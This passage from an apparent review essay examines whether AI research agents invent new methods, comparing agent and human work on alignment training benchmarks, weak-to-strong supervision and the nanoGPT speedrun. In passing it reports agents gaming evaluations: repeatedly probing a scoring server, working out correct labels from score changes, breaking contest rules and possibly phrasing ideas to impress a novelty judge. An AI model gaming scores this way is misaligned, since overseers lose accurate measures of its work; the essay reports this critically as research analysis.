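of the gap, even though no method closes more than 50%. The best of six equally good human ideas also benefits from luck, but by only about 1.27 standard errors, or 4.5 points. The agents would therefore lead by about five points without having a better idea.

The real inflation could be smaller, because all the methods were tested on the same questions, so their errors were partly shared, and many of the 150 were never close to winning. It could also be larger, because training adds random variation and a geometric mean is very sensitive to noise in its lowest component. Luck on this scale cannot explain the 57-point lead on jailbreaks, but it could explain a good part of the 14-point lead on sycophancy.

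Some independent evidence suggests that scores at the top of the leaderboard overstate the differences between methods. The researchers also used Petri, an automated audit in which a Claude model invents scenarios meant to provoke the fault and rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Nobody had used these audit scores to select methods. On deception, the original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Both methods did much better than no training, but the winner did no better than the mid-ranked method. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small target models may have reached their limits, but a similar pattern would also appear if the winner had come first by luck.

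### The same idea twice

To tell whether the agents had ideas that the researchers lacked, one has to compare the proposals themselves rather than their scores. Chen and colleagues publish one such pair, the best human idea and the best agent method for deception. Deception here means that a model states a fact correctly when asked plainly but contradicts it under pressure, for instance when the user offers a tip for a particular answer.

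Both proposals are based on consistency training, which collects the model's own answers to plain questions and trains it to give the same answers under pressure. They also cite some of the same papers, including a 2024 paper on consistency training, although the agent got that paper's title and authors wrong. The human proposal cites a 2025 study that had already tried consistency training against sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, the same target model.

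The two proposals differ in their refinements. The researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in. Because training a model to resist pressure might teach it to contradict everything, the agent built pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement, which the model had to affirm, and the other a false one, which it had to correct. The agent called this "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing". The human proposal also included true statements as controls, though not in matched pairs, so the agent's method is less unusual than its name suggests. More than half of all the agents' methods used matched pairs of some kind.

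In this case, the agents beat the researchers with an idea that one of the researchers also had. The agents drew it from the same published work, added a sensible refinement and had about 150 attempts at getting the details right. So a method can outscore everything a panel proposes without being obscure. This is only one pair of methods. The winning methods for other failures may have less in common with the human ideas, but a higher score alone is not a reason to think so.

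The agents' low cost is a reason to take them seriously as engineers. At the study's estimate of $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the processors that train the models. Eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200. If the literature contains good methods that nobody has combined or tuned properly, a search like this is a cheap way to find them.

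### Starting from a human idea

A researcher might still contribute by suggesting a better direction to the agents. Chen and colleagues tested this with 30 new runs, each starting from one of the human ideas. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, and could abandon it only after a fair trial. They did about as well as agents that chose their own direction in 30 other runs.

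Giving a team several ideas did not help either. On jailbreaks, the researchers compared teams that started with no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams in which each of the five agents had a different one. They measured variety by *entropy*, which is 0 bits when all recent proposals belong to one family of methods and 3 bits when they are spread evenly over all eight. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally common families, and teams with one started at 1.5 bits, equivalent to about 2.8. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to little more than a single family.

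Agents have converged on the same few methods in more than one group's setup. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on runs at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that independent reruns converged on the same strategies and made the same mistakes. The jailbreak result also suggests that giving agents separate starting points, as Anthropic did in its April study, may not be enough to keep their methods varied when they can see a shared leaderboard and copy the leading methods.

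The experiment does not show that human ideas are worthless to agents. Both sets of runs had access to the same literature, much of it written by people working on the same problems. If the researchers' proposals mostly came from that literature too, as the deception proposal did, they gave the agents little new information. An idea from outside the literature might have more effect, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

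### Asking for novelty

The agents may rely on familiar methods because they have no unfamiliar ideas, or because they have no reason to use the ones they have. An agent scored only on benchmarks gains nothing from originality if a published method works. Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by having Claude models rate how novel the agents' ideas were.

The judges could search the web and had to name the closest earlier papers. They rated each idea from 1 to 100 on how much it differed from published work and, separately, on surprise, meaning how unlikely a researcher would be to come up with it. On the surprise scale, 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, 41 to 60 means a non-obvious adaptation, and 61 to 80 means an idea that most researchers would not think to try. The 61 to 80 range is close to the definition of an esoteric method.

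When the agents were under no pressure to be original, their ideas were rated lower than the human ideas. Human ideas averaged 45 for dissimilarity and 42 for surprise. Typical agent ideas averaged 37 and 33, and the seven winning methods averaged 42 and 36. Model judges are unreliable, but their known bias is towards output from models like themselves, so it probably does not explain why the human ideas scored higher.

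The researchers then repeated the search on sycophancy and power seeking, but let an agent train a method only if a Claude judge rated the method's surprise above 60. An agent whose method was rejected could try again any number of times. The winning method's surprise score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, though the second figure comes from a single proposal.

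The rise is unremarkable, because the rule only let through scores above 60. Unlimited attempts also bring back the best-of-many problem, since an agent that keeps submitting may eventually get a lucky rating. It may also learn to describe an ordinary idea in a way that impresses the judge.

The methods still worked. On power seeking, the best one closed 41% of the gap, the same as without the rule. On sycophancy, the best one closed 34%, compared with 23% without the rule, although a difference of that size between two single runs may be chance. In the behavioural audit, the novel method for power seeking was far safer than the ordinary winner in conversations of every length tested, but the one for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary winner and barely better than the original model.

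The agents therefore seem to have had workable ideas that they did not use by default. What the researchers rewarded probably explains some of the similarity among the 1,601 methods, and may also explain some of the familiar ideas that Prime Intellect saw in its training contest. It is much less clear how original the unused ideas are. The experiment covered two failures with one run each, and no human expert rated the results. The account gives scores for the two winning methods but does not describe them, so a specialist could not tell whether they contain a new part or an unusual combination of old ones.

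## The weak-to-strong methods, component by component

Anthropic's April 2026 study covered a single research problem, but Wen and colleagues published pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-plain language) for five of the methods their agents found. This lets us look for earlier work behind each part of those methods. One of the five is Overlap Density, the method the researchers call "alien".

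### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers study weak-to-strong supervision because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. Nobody can test that directly yet, so researchers use a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the smarter system. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced this setup in 2023, and the research group EleutherAI describes it in three steps. The small model, the teacher, learns a task from correct answers, then labels new examples. The large model, the student, trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. Finally, another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, and its score serves as the ceiling for the student's.

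The performance gap recovered, or PGR, shows how far the student gets from the teacher's accuracy to the ceiling:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 4.6/20, or 0.23. One that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

A student can outperform its teacher because it learned a great deal in its original training. If the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern that the student can detect, the pattern behind the correct labels is easier to learn than the mistakes. Wen and colleagues also allowed methods that draw out what the student learned in its original training without relying on the teacher. A high PGR can therefore mean that the student learned well from bad labels, or that the method was good at drawing out this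 earlier learning.

In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. Some of the test questions came from the same collections as the training data, and the rest from two other benchmarks.

### What the agents beat

The researchers' best PGR, 0.23, came from tuning four published methods. The simplest trained the student on all of the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. A third, unsupervised elicitation, relied on the student's own answers. The last trained the student to write critiques to help the teacher judge better. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached a PGR of 0.97.

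This is a large improvement on tuned versions of known methods, but it is little evidence of what people could have invented, because the two researchers were adjusting other people's methods and not looking for new ones. They also had less time. At eight hours a day for seven days, they would have worked 112 hours in total, compared with the agents' 800. The agents also received the researchers' code for the baselines, so they could start from where the researchers had finished.

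Some separate evidence suggests that people find the problem hard. EleutherAI tried several changes to the basic recipe, and only one showed possible signs of helping consistently, which was an extra term that rewards the student for being confident. But those experiments used a different setup, so they don't show how well a human team would do on Anthropic's task.

The agents' scores are probably somewhat too high. An agent could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as it liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a method. The agents also found several shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted, such as working out correct labels from changes in the score. Limiting submissions suppressed this only when agents were allowed around ten submissions over hundreds of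 hours of work.

The five published methods had PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93. Wen and colleagues do not identify the method that reached 0.97, so it may or may not be a variant of one of these. Small differences among the five mean little. With a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, PGRs of 0.75 and 0.78 differ by 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

### Deciding which labels to trust

The simplest of the five is the *MDL curriculum*, which scored 0.68. MDL stands for minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data gives the shortest total description, counting both the explanation and its exceptions. The method uses the teacher's confidence in place of a calculated description length, on the assumption that examples the teacher labels confidently follow simple patterns and would therefore compress well. The student trains on the more confident half of the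 examples for two passes, then on all the examples for three passes, with updates half as large so that it does not forget what it learned first.

Apart from its reference to information theory, this method consists of training on confident labels first and then on everything else. Training on confident labels was one of the four methods the researchers had tuned, and starting with easy examples before adding harder ones is an established technique called curriculum learning. The only other element is the exact schedule, which makes the method an adaptation at most.

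Yet it scored almost three times as high as the best human-tuned method. The second phase may account for much of the gain, since it gives the student the examples that the baseline discards. The agent may also have found better settings or had a lucky run. Wen and colleagues do not report what the first phase achieves alone with the same settings, so we cannot separate these explanations. Either way, a method with hardly any new ideas can beat this baseline by a wide margin.

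*Epiplexity*, which scored 0.62, comes from a more recent paper, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The paper coined the word, short for "epistemic complexity", for the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. A page of random characters contains a lot of information in the usual mathematical sense, but a model can learn almost nothing from it. A set of animal pictures contains patterns that the model can store in its weights and perhaps use again on another task. Formally, epiplexity is the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed computing budget. As a simple estimate, the paper suggests the area between the training loss curve and its final level.

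The agents' method applies this to individual examples. It first splits the training data in two, trains one copy of the student on each half and has each copy label the other half, so that no example gets its label from a model trained on it. In a trial run with these new labels, it then records how much the loss on each example falls between the first and last time the model trains on it. The method treats a large fall as real structure and a fall near zero as noise. The 60% of examples with the largest falls keep their labels. The method moves the other labels towards ½, which favours neither class, and moves them furthest for the examples with the smallest falls. For example, a label of 0.9 becomes about 0.88 if the example's fall is at the 30th percentile, and about 0.68 if it is at the 10th. The student then trains on all the examples with the adjusted labels.

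The agents' method measures how far the loss on an example falls, whereas the paper's measure is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss on one example goes 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and on another 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 0.5. Both fall by 1.5, so the agents' method treats them alike, but the areas are 2.0 and 3.8 because the second example took longer to learn. Finzi and colleagues also define epiplexity for whole datasets, and it is not obvious that the definition makes sense for a single example. If the student already finds an example easy, its loss starts low and cannot fall much, so the method would wrongly treat a correct label as noise. The student could also memorise a wrong label, which would produce a large fall and make the label look correct.

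Apart from its name, the method is made of familiar parts. Researchers were already using changes in loss to look for mislabelled examples before 2026, and label smoothing, which makes labels less certain, is a textbook technique. The agent turned a new theoretical measure into a crude score for individual examples and used that score to control the smoothing. This counts as "adapted" on METR's scale of origins.

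Finzi and colleagues published their paper in January 2026, three months before Anthropic published its study, and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably finished most of its training by then. The agent therefore probably found the word through a search or in something the researchers gave it. If so, it turned an abstract idea from a very recent paper into a working method within days, which is impressive, though not for its originality.

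### Correcting the teacher

The *EM posterior* method, which scored 0.78, estimates when the teacher is wrong. It first has the untrained student compare the two replies using three differently worded prompts, each with the replies in both orders, which gives six comparisons. Their average shows which reply the student prefers, and their spread shows how stable that preference is.

The method then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example. It fits two probabilities, the chance that the teacher picks reply A when A really is better and the chance that it picks A when B is better. Both depend on the teacher's confidence, the student's average opinion, the spread and whether the two models agree. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with the student's opinion:

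P(A is better | teacher's label) ∝ P(teacher's label | A is better) · P(A is better | student's opinion)

Suppose that the student gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. Where the teacher is fairly reliable, it might pick B 20% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The new probability for A is then

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.40

so the teacher's label changes the verdict. On a kind of example where the teacher is little better than a coin toss, the two figures might be 45% and 55%. The probability for A then stays at about 0.66, close to the student's original opinion.

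The student trains on these corrected labels. Its predictions should then be better than the untrained student's, so the method uses them to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, corrects the labels again and trains the student once more. Alternating between estimating hidden answers and refitting the model that produced them is called expectation–maximization, or EM.

The basic idea dates from 1979, when the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene used EM to estimate doctors' error rates from their conflicting assessments of patients, without knowing the correct answers. Machine-learning researchers later built an approach around combining unreliable sources of labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) describes a version in which a "label model", often probabilistic, combines several weak sources and then acts as the teacher.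 Letting a labeller's error rate depend on the example is also a known extension.

The agent's version uses a single weak teacher and treats the student's predictions before training as the starting probability. This fits the problem well, and someone who knew this literature could plausibly have proposed it. Wen and colleagues mention this type of method when they discuss research taste, saying that modelling the probability that a label is correct may sound elegant but perform worse than having a model learn from its own outputs. So they knew the approach but could not have known in advance how well it would perform.

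### Looking for agreement inside the student

The highest-scoring of the five methods, at 0.93, combines *contrast-consistent search* (CCS) with *evolution strategies*. Collin Burns and colleagues published CCS in 2022 as a way to find which statements a model represents as true without using any correct answers. They trained a small probe on the model's internal signals for a statement and its opposite. The training pushed the probe to give the two statements probabilities that add up to 1. It also pushed those probabilities away from 50%, because a probe that gave 50% to every statement would meet the first condition.

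In the agents' version, the contrasting pair is the same two replies shown in both orders. The method trains a probe on each layer of the student and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The probe can separate better replies from worse ones but does not identify which are better, so the method chooses the orientation that agrees with the teacher on most examples. It then weights each training example by the higher of the probe's and teacher's confidences if they agree, or by a small fraction of the lower one if they disagree. The student trains once on examples sampled according to these weights.

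So far this is a known probe used as a filter. The next step is more unusual. The method makes small random changes to a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. It tries each change in both directions on 200 unlabelled examples and moves the adapter towards whichever direction scores higher. If p is the probability that the student gives to reply A when A comes first, and q the probability it gives to reply B when B comes first, the score for an example is

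(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) · |2p − 1|

The first factor measures whether the student gives the same verdict in both orders, and the second measures its confidence. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the student prefers A in both orders and scores 0.8. With p = q = 0.9, it prefers whichever comes first and scores 0.16. A student that always answers 50% scores zero.

CCS requires these same two properties, consistency and confidence, of its probe. The agent reused the principle from one part of the method to train the student itself. That seems to be the most original step, although a fairly natural one for someone who already has CCS in mind. Evolution strategies date from the 1960s, so the search procedure is not new either. It's also not clear why the method needs evolution strategies, because the score changes smoothly with the student's weights almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient-based training could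 try to raise it too.

This score doesn't measure whether the verdict is right, so a student that is confidently wrong in both orders scores very well. The first round of training presumably keeps the student accurate enough for the search to help. The method runs the whole procedure 16 times with different random seeds, removes the most extreme predictions, and averages the rest. Averaging usually improves accuracy by itself, so if the ceiling is a single model, as in EleutherAI's description, the ensemble has an advantage unrelated to better supervision.

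An ablation would show how much of the 0.93 depends on each part. Wen and colleagues report that the agents usually ran many ablations as they worked and removed most parts that did not help. But the researchers do not publish the ablation results for this method, so it is unclear whether the unusual step matters.

### Where the "alien" method came from

Overlap Density, which scored 0.75, is the study's best candidate for an idea that people would not have had. But Shin, Cooper and Sala had already introduced a quantity called overlap density for weak-to-strong supervision in 2024.

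Shin and colleagues distinguish easy patterns in the data, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can learn. In the chat task, an easy pattern might be that one reply ignores the question, and a hard one that a reply contains a subtle reasoning error. If the worse reply has both faults, the teacher can label the pair correctly because of the first, and the student can use that label to learn about the second. The student can then judge pairs that differ only in their reasoning, where the teacher would be guessing. Shin and colleagues call examples with both patterns overlap points, and overlap density is the share of these points in a dataset.

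Overlap points are hard to find because the patterns aren't labeled in real data. Shin and colleagues first set aside the examples on which the teacher has low confidence, because these probably contain only the hard pattern. They then compare each remaining example with that group using the inner product, which measures how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In the simplest case, an example is a pair of numbers, one for each pattern. An easy-only example is (1, 0), a hard-only example is (0, 1) and an overlap point is (1, 1). The inner product with the hard-only example is 0 for the easy-only example and 1 for the overlap point, so a threshold can separate the two.

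Shin and colleagues tested this with language models on 19 datasets, using a Qwen model with half a billion weights as the teacher, as Anthropic later did. The student generally improved as the share of detected overlap points in its training data rose. On some datasets the method didn't help, because there were too few of these points or the detection was too noisy. They also built a procedure that estimates the overlap density of several data sources and draws more examples from the source with the highest density. So selecting training data by overlap density to improve a student was already a published method.

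The agents detect good examples differently. Their method turns each example into an *embedding*, a list of numbers from inside the untrained student, and adds up four scores:

- **Predictability**: whether a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the embedding, after training on other examples.
- **Smoothness**: how many of the nearest examples have the same label.
- **Density**: how close the nearest examples are.
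- **Moderate uncertainty**: how close the teacher's uncertainty is to half the maximum, which corresponds to being about 89% sure.

The student then trains on the half of the examples with the highest total, balanced between the two possible answers.

None of the four components is new by itself. For decades, researchers have cleaned data by checking each label against the labels of neighbouring examples or against the predictions of a classifier trained on the rest of the data. They have also long used density and uncertainty to choose which examples to label. The weighted sum and the uncertainty target may well be new, but they are the kind of detail people settle by trying different values.

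It is also doubtful whether the agents' score measures overlap. An example with only the easy pattern could have a very predictable label and lie in a crowded region among neighbours with the same label, so it would do well on the first three scores. Only the fourth would count against it, because the teacher is likely to be too sure of its label. The method may help mainly by removing examples with wrong labels, in which case the theory behind its name would explain little of the result. Removing the fourth score, or checking how many of the chosen examples Shin and colleagues' procedure would also choose, would help settle this.

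Wen and colleagues do not mention the 2024 paper when they describe the method. The agent may have found the paper in a search, or Claude may have learned the term in training. It is much less likely that the agent independently invented the same name for the same problem. On METR's scale, the method is "adapted" because its aim has a clear source but its detection procedure is substantially different.

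Whether the method is esoteric depends on which researchers one means. At least three researchers had thought of the central idea more than a year earlier, and anyone who followed the literature on weak-to-strong supervision could have read about it. The Anthropic team may not have known the paper, or may have found this particular mixture of scores strange, but neither possibility would show that specialists were unlikely to propose the method.

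### Who chose the directions

The researchers supplied the directions in which the agents unexpectedly succeeded. They gave each of the nine agents a different short, deliberately vague suggestion to start from. Anthropic mentions suggestions to use interpretability tools, which are used to examine a model's internal signals, and to reweight the training data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes another suggestion, to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation.

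These suggestions resemble the published methods quite closely. The CCS method uses internal signals and reweights the data, and the EM posterior method combines the teacher's labels with the student's predictions. The agents did all the work of turning these short phrases into working methods, but people had already pointed them towards the right area.

A second team of nine agents worked without these suggestions. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families. Ideas stayed varied in the team with assigned directions but quickly became less varied in the undirected team, which favoured approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The undirected team still reached almost three times the human baseline, or just under 0.69. Most of the lead over the two researchers therefore did not depend on human directions. The further rise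 to 0.97 may have, although with only one team in each condition, luck could also account for some of that difference.

The researchers also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and more rounds of sampling and debate only partly fixed this. Others sounded sensible but failed in practice, and agents committed to them could not easily change course. It seems Claude can develop ideas in many families but keeps returning to a few when left to choose.

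Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that people's only meaningful role in the research was choosing the directions. It is not certain that people are needed even for that. Chen and colleagues gave their agents human ideas and found no benefit, but those ideas were detailed proposals for different problems. Vague suggestions may help where detailed ones do not, perhaps because they lead agents to try different approaches without tying them to a plan. If that is the reason, choosing directions at random from a list of method families might work as well as having an expert choose them. Neither study tested this.

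### Whether the methods work elsewhere

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods that agents had found on the chat task and applied them to maths and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to the methods' settings but not to their components. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. This second method relied heavily on the untrained student's answers, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

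The first result is good evidence that at least one method works on more than a single dataset. But the researchers do not identify that method, so nobody can trace it to earlier work from their description. The failure of the second method is consistent with how several of these methods work. They use the student's existing knowledge of the task to correct the teacher, so that knowledge must already be substantial.

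The EM posterior method did less well on a full-sized commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. In the technical post, Wen and colleagues report testing it on data about which chat replies people found more helpful. The best version improved the score by half a point, which was within the range of chance. The student's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels much. The researchers suspect that they asked for these preferences badly, because they had the model answer A or B in a single token (a word or part of a word) without reasoning first.

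Anthropic's post for general readers describes the method tested on Sonnet 4 as the agents' "most effective", and Clark repeats this. But the technical post identifies it as the EM posterior method, which scored 0.78 on the chat task, below both the CCS method and the unnamed method that reached 0.97. If the technical post is right, the failure on Sonnet 4 is not direct evidence about the agents' best method, and the researchers have not reported testing that method on a commercial model.

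## Agents and humans on the nanoGPT speedrun

Anthropic compared its agents with two researchers who had a week. The nanoGPT speedrun allows a much harder comparison, because dozens of people have worked on the same small training problem in public since May 2024. An agent can start from the best result so far, and anyone can look up which ideas had already worked.

### The contest

The contest started from a script that took 45 minutes to train a GPT model with 124 million weights on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Contestants keep the hardware and the target but may change nearly everything else, from the model's architecture to the low-level programs that run it. A second track uses a model with 350 million weights and a target loss of 2.92.

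Track 3 counts training steps instead of time. It fixes the model and the data, so contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the initial weights and the schedule for the size of the updates. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) points out that an optimizer that takes longer to train the model can still win if it needs fewer steps.

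Each record is a proposed change to shared code, with the exact edits, a description and often the paper or post the idea came from. This makes ideas much easier to trace than in a finished paper. The history is also partly self-correcting, because anyone who finds that an earlier addition is useless can remove it and set a new record. But it omits failures, so nobody can tell from it how many bad ideas a person or an agent tried.

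### How Muon works

The contest's best-known invention is Muon, the optimizer that Kimi K3 tried to improve by changing its coefficients. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, introduced it there in 2024. It handles the weight matrices in the model's hidden layers, while an older optimizer called AdamW handles the other weights. For each matrix, one step of Muon works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient G, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly.
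2. Add it to a fading total of earlier gradients, M ← μM + G, where μ is a little below 1. This is called momentum, and it smooths out the noise from individual batches of data.
3. Divide M by its overall size to get a matrix X whose singular values all lie between 0 and 1.
4. Replace X five times with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, where a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.
5. Multiply the result by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.

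The fourth step distinguishes Muon from ordinary momentum. Any matrix can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and S holds the singular values, the strength of the change in each direction. The formula leaves U and V the same and turns each singular value x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵. Suppose one direction has a strength of 0.9 and another 0.1, a ninefold difference. Applying the formula five times takes the weaker one to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71, while the stronger one ends at 0.68, so the two are almost equal.

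Muon's designers found that deviations from 1 of up to about 0.3 did no harm, so they chose coefficients that raise weak directions quickly, even though the values then don't settle at 1. Kimi K3 found in 2026 that nearly exact values brought no benefit, which agrees with the designers' earlier finding. It is less clear why the method helps. A few strong directions dominate ordinary updates, and the designers suspect that the weak ones also matter for learning.

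*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of more than 30% in sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of data, with less than 3% extra running time. Developers later used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. PyTorch, one of the main machine learning libraries, now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's way of setting the learning rate and one from Moonshot, the company behind Kimi.

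Muon also closely resembled earlier methods. David Carlson and colleagues evened out the singular values of gradients in 2015, with a slower calculation. The 2018 optimizer Shampoo gives the same evened-out update if its memory of earlier steps is removed. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues evened out the gradient first and applied momentum afterwards, but well-tuned ordinary momentum outperformed their method. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested the Newton–Schulz calculation for Shampoo. Muon applies momentum first and uses the Newton–Schulz calculation, which needs less compute, with tuned coefficients.

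METR counts Muon as invented, but someone who judged it as strictly as one can judge an agent's method might well call it a recombination. If an agent's method is considered less original because every ingredient resembles something in the literature, Muon should be too. Muon stands out because it worked where a very similar method had failed, and because many other people then adopted it.

### Where 77 records came from

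Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records on the main track and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR broke down the speedup by the origin of each idea. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors give the whole speedup, apart from rounding. When the changes are grouped by depth instead, shallow and moderate changes together account for a factor of about 21.

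Muon's designers credit it with a 1.35-fold speedup, which would leave a factor of only about 1.2 for all the other inventions in the contest combined. One record was a 30% improvement that came largely from switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for programming attention. So even human researchers make most of their progress on this problem by finding good existing ideas and fitting them in.

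However, the totals partly reflect timing. The first 20 records mostly brought a slow script up to date with published research, and Muon was the only invention among them. From January 2025 onwards, when there was less left to import, a third of the records were inventions. According to METR, one of these, Paired Head Attention, had no clear precedent. METR later estimated that an invented change takes people about eight times as much work per 1% of speedup as an imported one, although a language model produced the underlying estimates by reading the code.

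Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Hiverge's agent improved how the processors share work and how some of the model's layers connect. Intology's Locus merged several calculations into one low-level program. Aster improved how another low-level program reads memory, and Station changed the learning-rate schedule and started training on shorter texts. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the gain from each record since January 2025. These four saved 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%, compared with about 1% for a typical human record.

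Station also discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Finding it required a careful look at something everyone assumed was working, but no new method.

METR counts none of the four records as an invention, but warns that they closely resemble recent human records and cannot show that agents have shallower ideas. If a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random would still include none about 20% of the time, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.2. We also don't know how much the human partners directed the agents, how much computing power the agents used, or how often they failed.

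### Agents on the clock

In an early controlled run, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (*Progress over Points*, 2025) had OpenAI's o3 rewrite the leading script from August 2025. Their evolutionary search tested about 900 programs, with o3 suggesting each change. The best program cut the time from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds, mainly by storing the matrices that Muon handles at lower precision. Lowering precision is a standard way to save time, and a later human record included a similar change.

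Jin and colleagues also report "novel algorithmic ideas", but their examples did not produce the best time. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a component that predicts how difficult each token is and sends easy ones through a smaller network. It called this a "revolutionary idea" in a code comment, although researchers had been working for years on ways to vary the computation per token.

In its runs, published in July 2026, METR estimated the cost of progress. It first asked two prolific contributors, who said they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." From this and other estimates, METR assumed that a 1% gain takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

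It then gave agents running on six models up to $10,000 each for the model and processors, and five days to improve a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. Careful retesting showed that Claude Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had gained nothing, and their apparent progress was random variation in the timings.

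METR summarises this as an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same gain. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people could gain 1% for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would drop to $120. The setup was also wasteful, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the maximum gain much.

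The contest's maintainer reviewed ten changes from the two best runs and would have accepted seven, four of them with the reservation that they were less general. One of the three rejected changes stopped updating part of the network when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. That saves time in the contest but is too specific to that target to be useful elsewhere. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of preparing data on the CPUs, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the timings in its own logs.

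Still, the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the script, largely different combinations of a few settings. METR believes that neither model had been exposed to later records, so they probably found their improvements independently. But when METR started agents from an older, five-minute version, it found that later records had leaked into the models' training data.

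Intology ran a similar test called NanoGPT-Bench, which gave agents about 2.7 days on one machine without internet access. According to Prime Intellect, the agents recovered less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months.

### A record with human parts

Agents did better on Track 3. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes two weeks of work by two coding agents, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. They ran about 10,000 experiments and used about 14,000 processor-hours. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the standard version of Muon needed 3,500 steps, and the best public entry at the start needed 3,225. Claude Code finished at 2,930 steps and Codex at 2,950, both ahead of the best human entry at 2,990.

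The agents could read other people's entries, and their logs record how they learned of three variants of Muon. One of these, NorMuon, rescales the rows of the update after the Newton–Schulz calculation. A helper agent suggested it to Codex, which treated it as an early candidate. Claude found it about 15 hours into the run while reading scripts from the contest's other tracks, and put it on a list of tricks to try later.

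MuonEq rescales before the Newton–Schulz calculation, while NorMuon rescales after it. Claude got the idea for MuonEq from a helper that had been reading other people's entries. Codex tried it about 74 hours after its first NorMuon experiment. Prime Intellect considers the two variants nearly the same idea, so someone who had just tested NorMuon might be expected to think of MuonEq without help.

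Contra-Muon, which changes the update after the calculation, came from a contestant called nilin. Claude found it only because Claude had stopped working and downloaded the latest entries when the team restarted it. Neither agent reliably checked for new entries during a run. Contra-Muon later became part of both agents' best recipes. In a thank-you note to the contestants, Claude called nilin's work "literally the backbone of my v3 stack", meaning its final recipe.

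The record is therefore an engineering achievement that relied on ideas people had published days or weeks earlier. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or concentrated too much on one method. The team also had the agents remove components one at a time to see which still helped. A thorough round of this improved Claude's record by about 20 steps, because some components had been hurting performance.

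### The run that required new ideas

Between the first and second rounds, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, so the agents could no longer just recombine public entries, papers and their own earlier results. They produced many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

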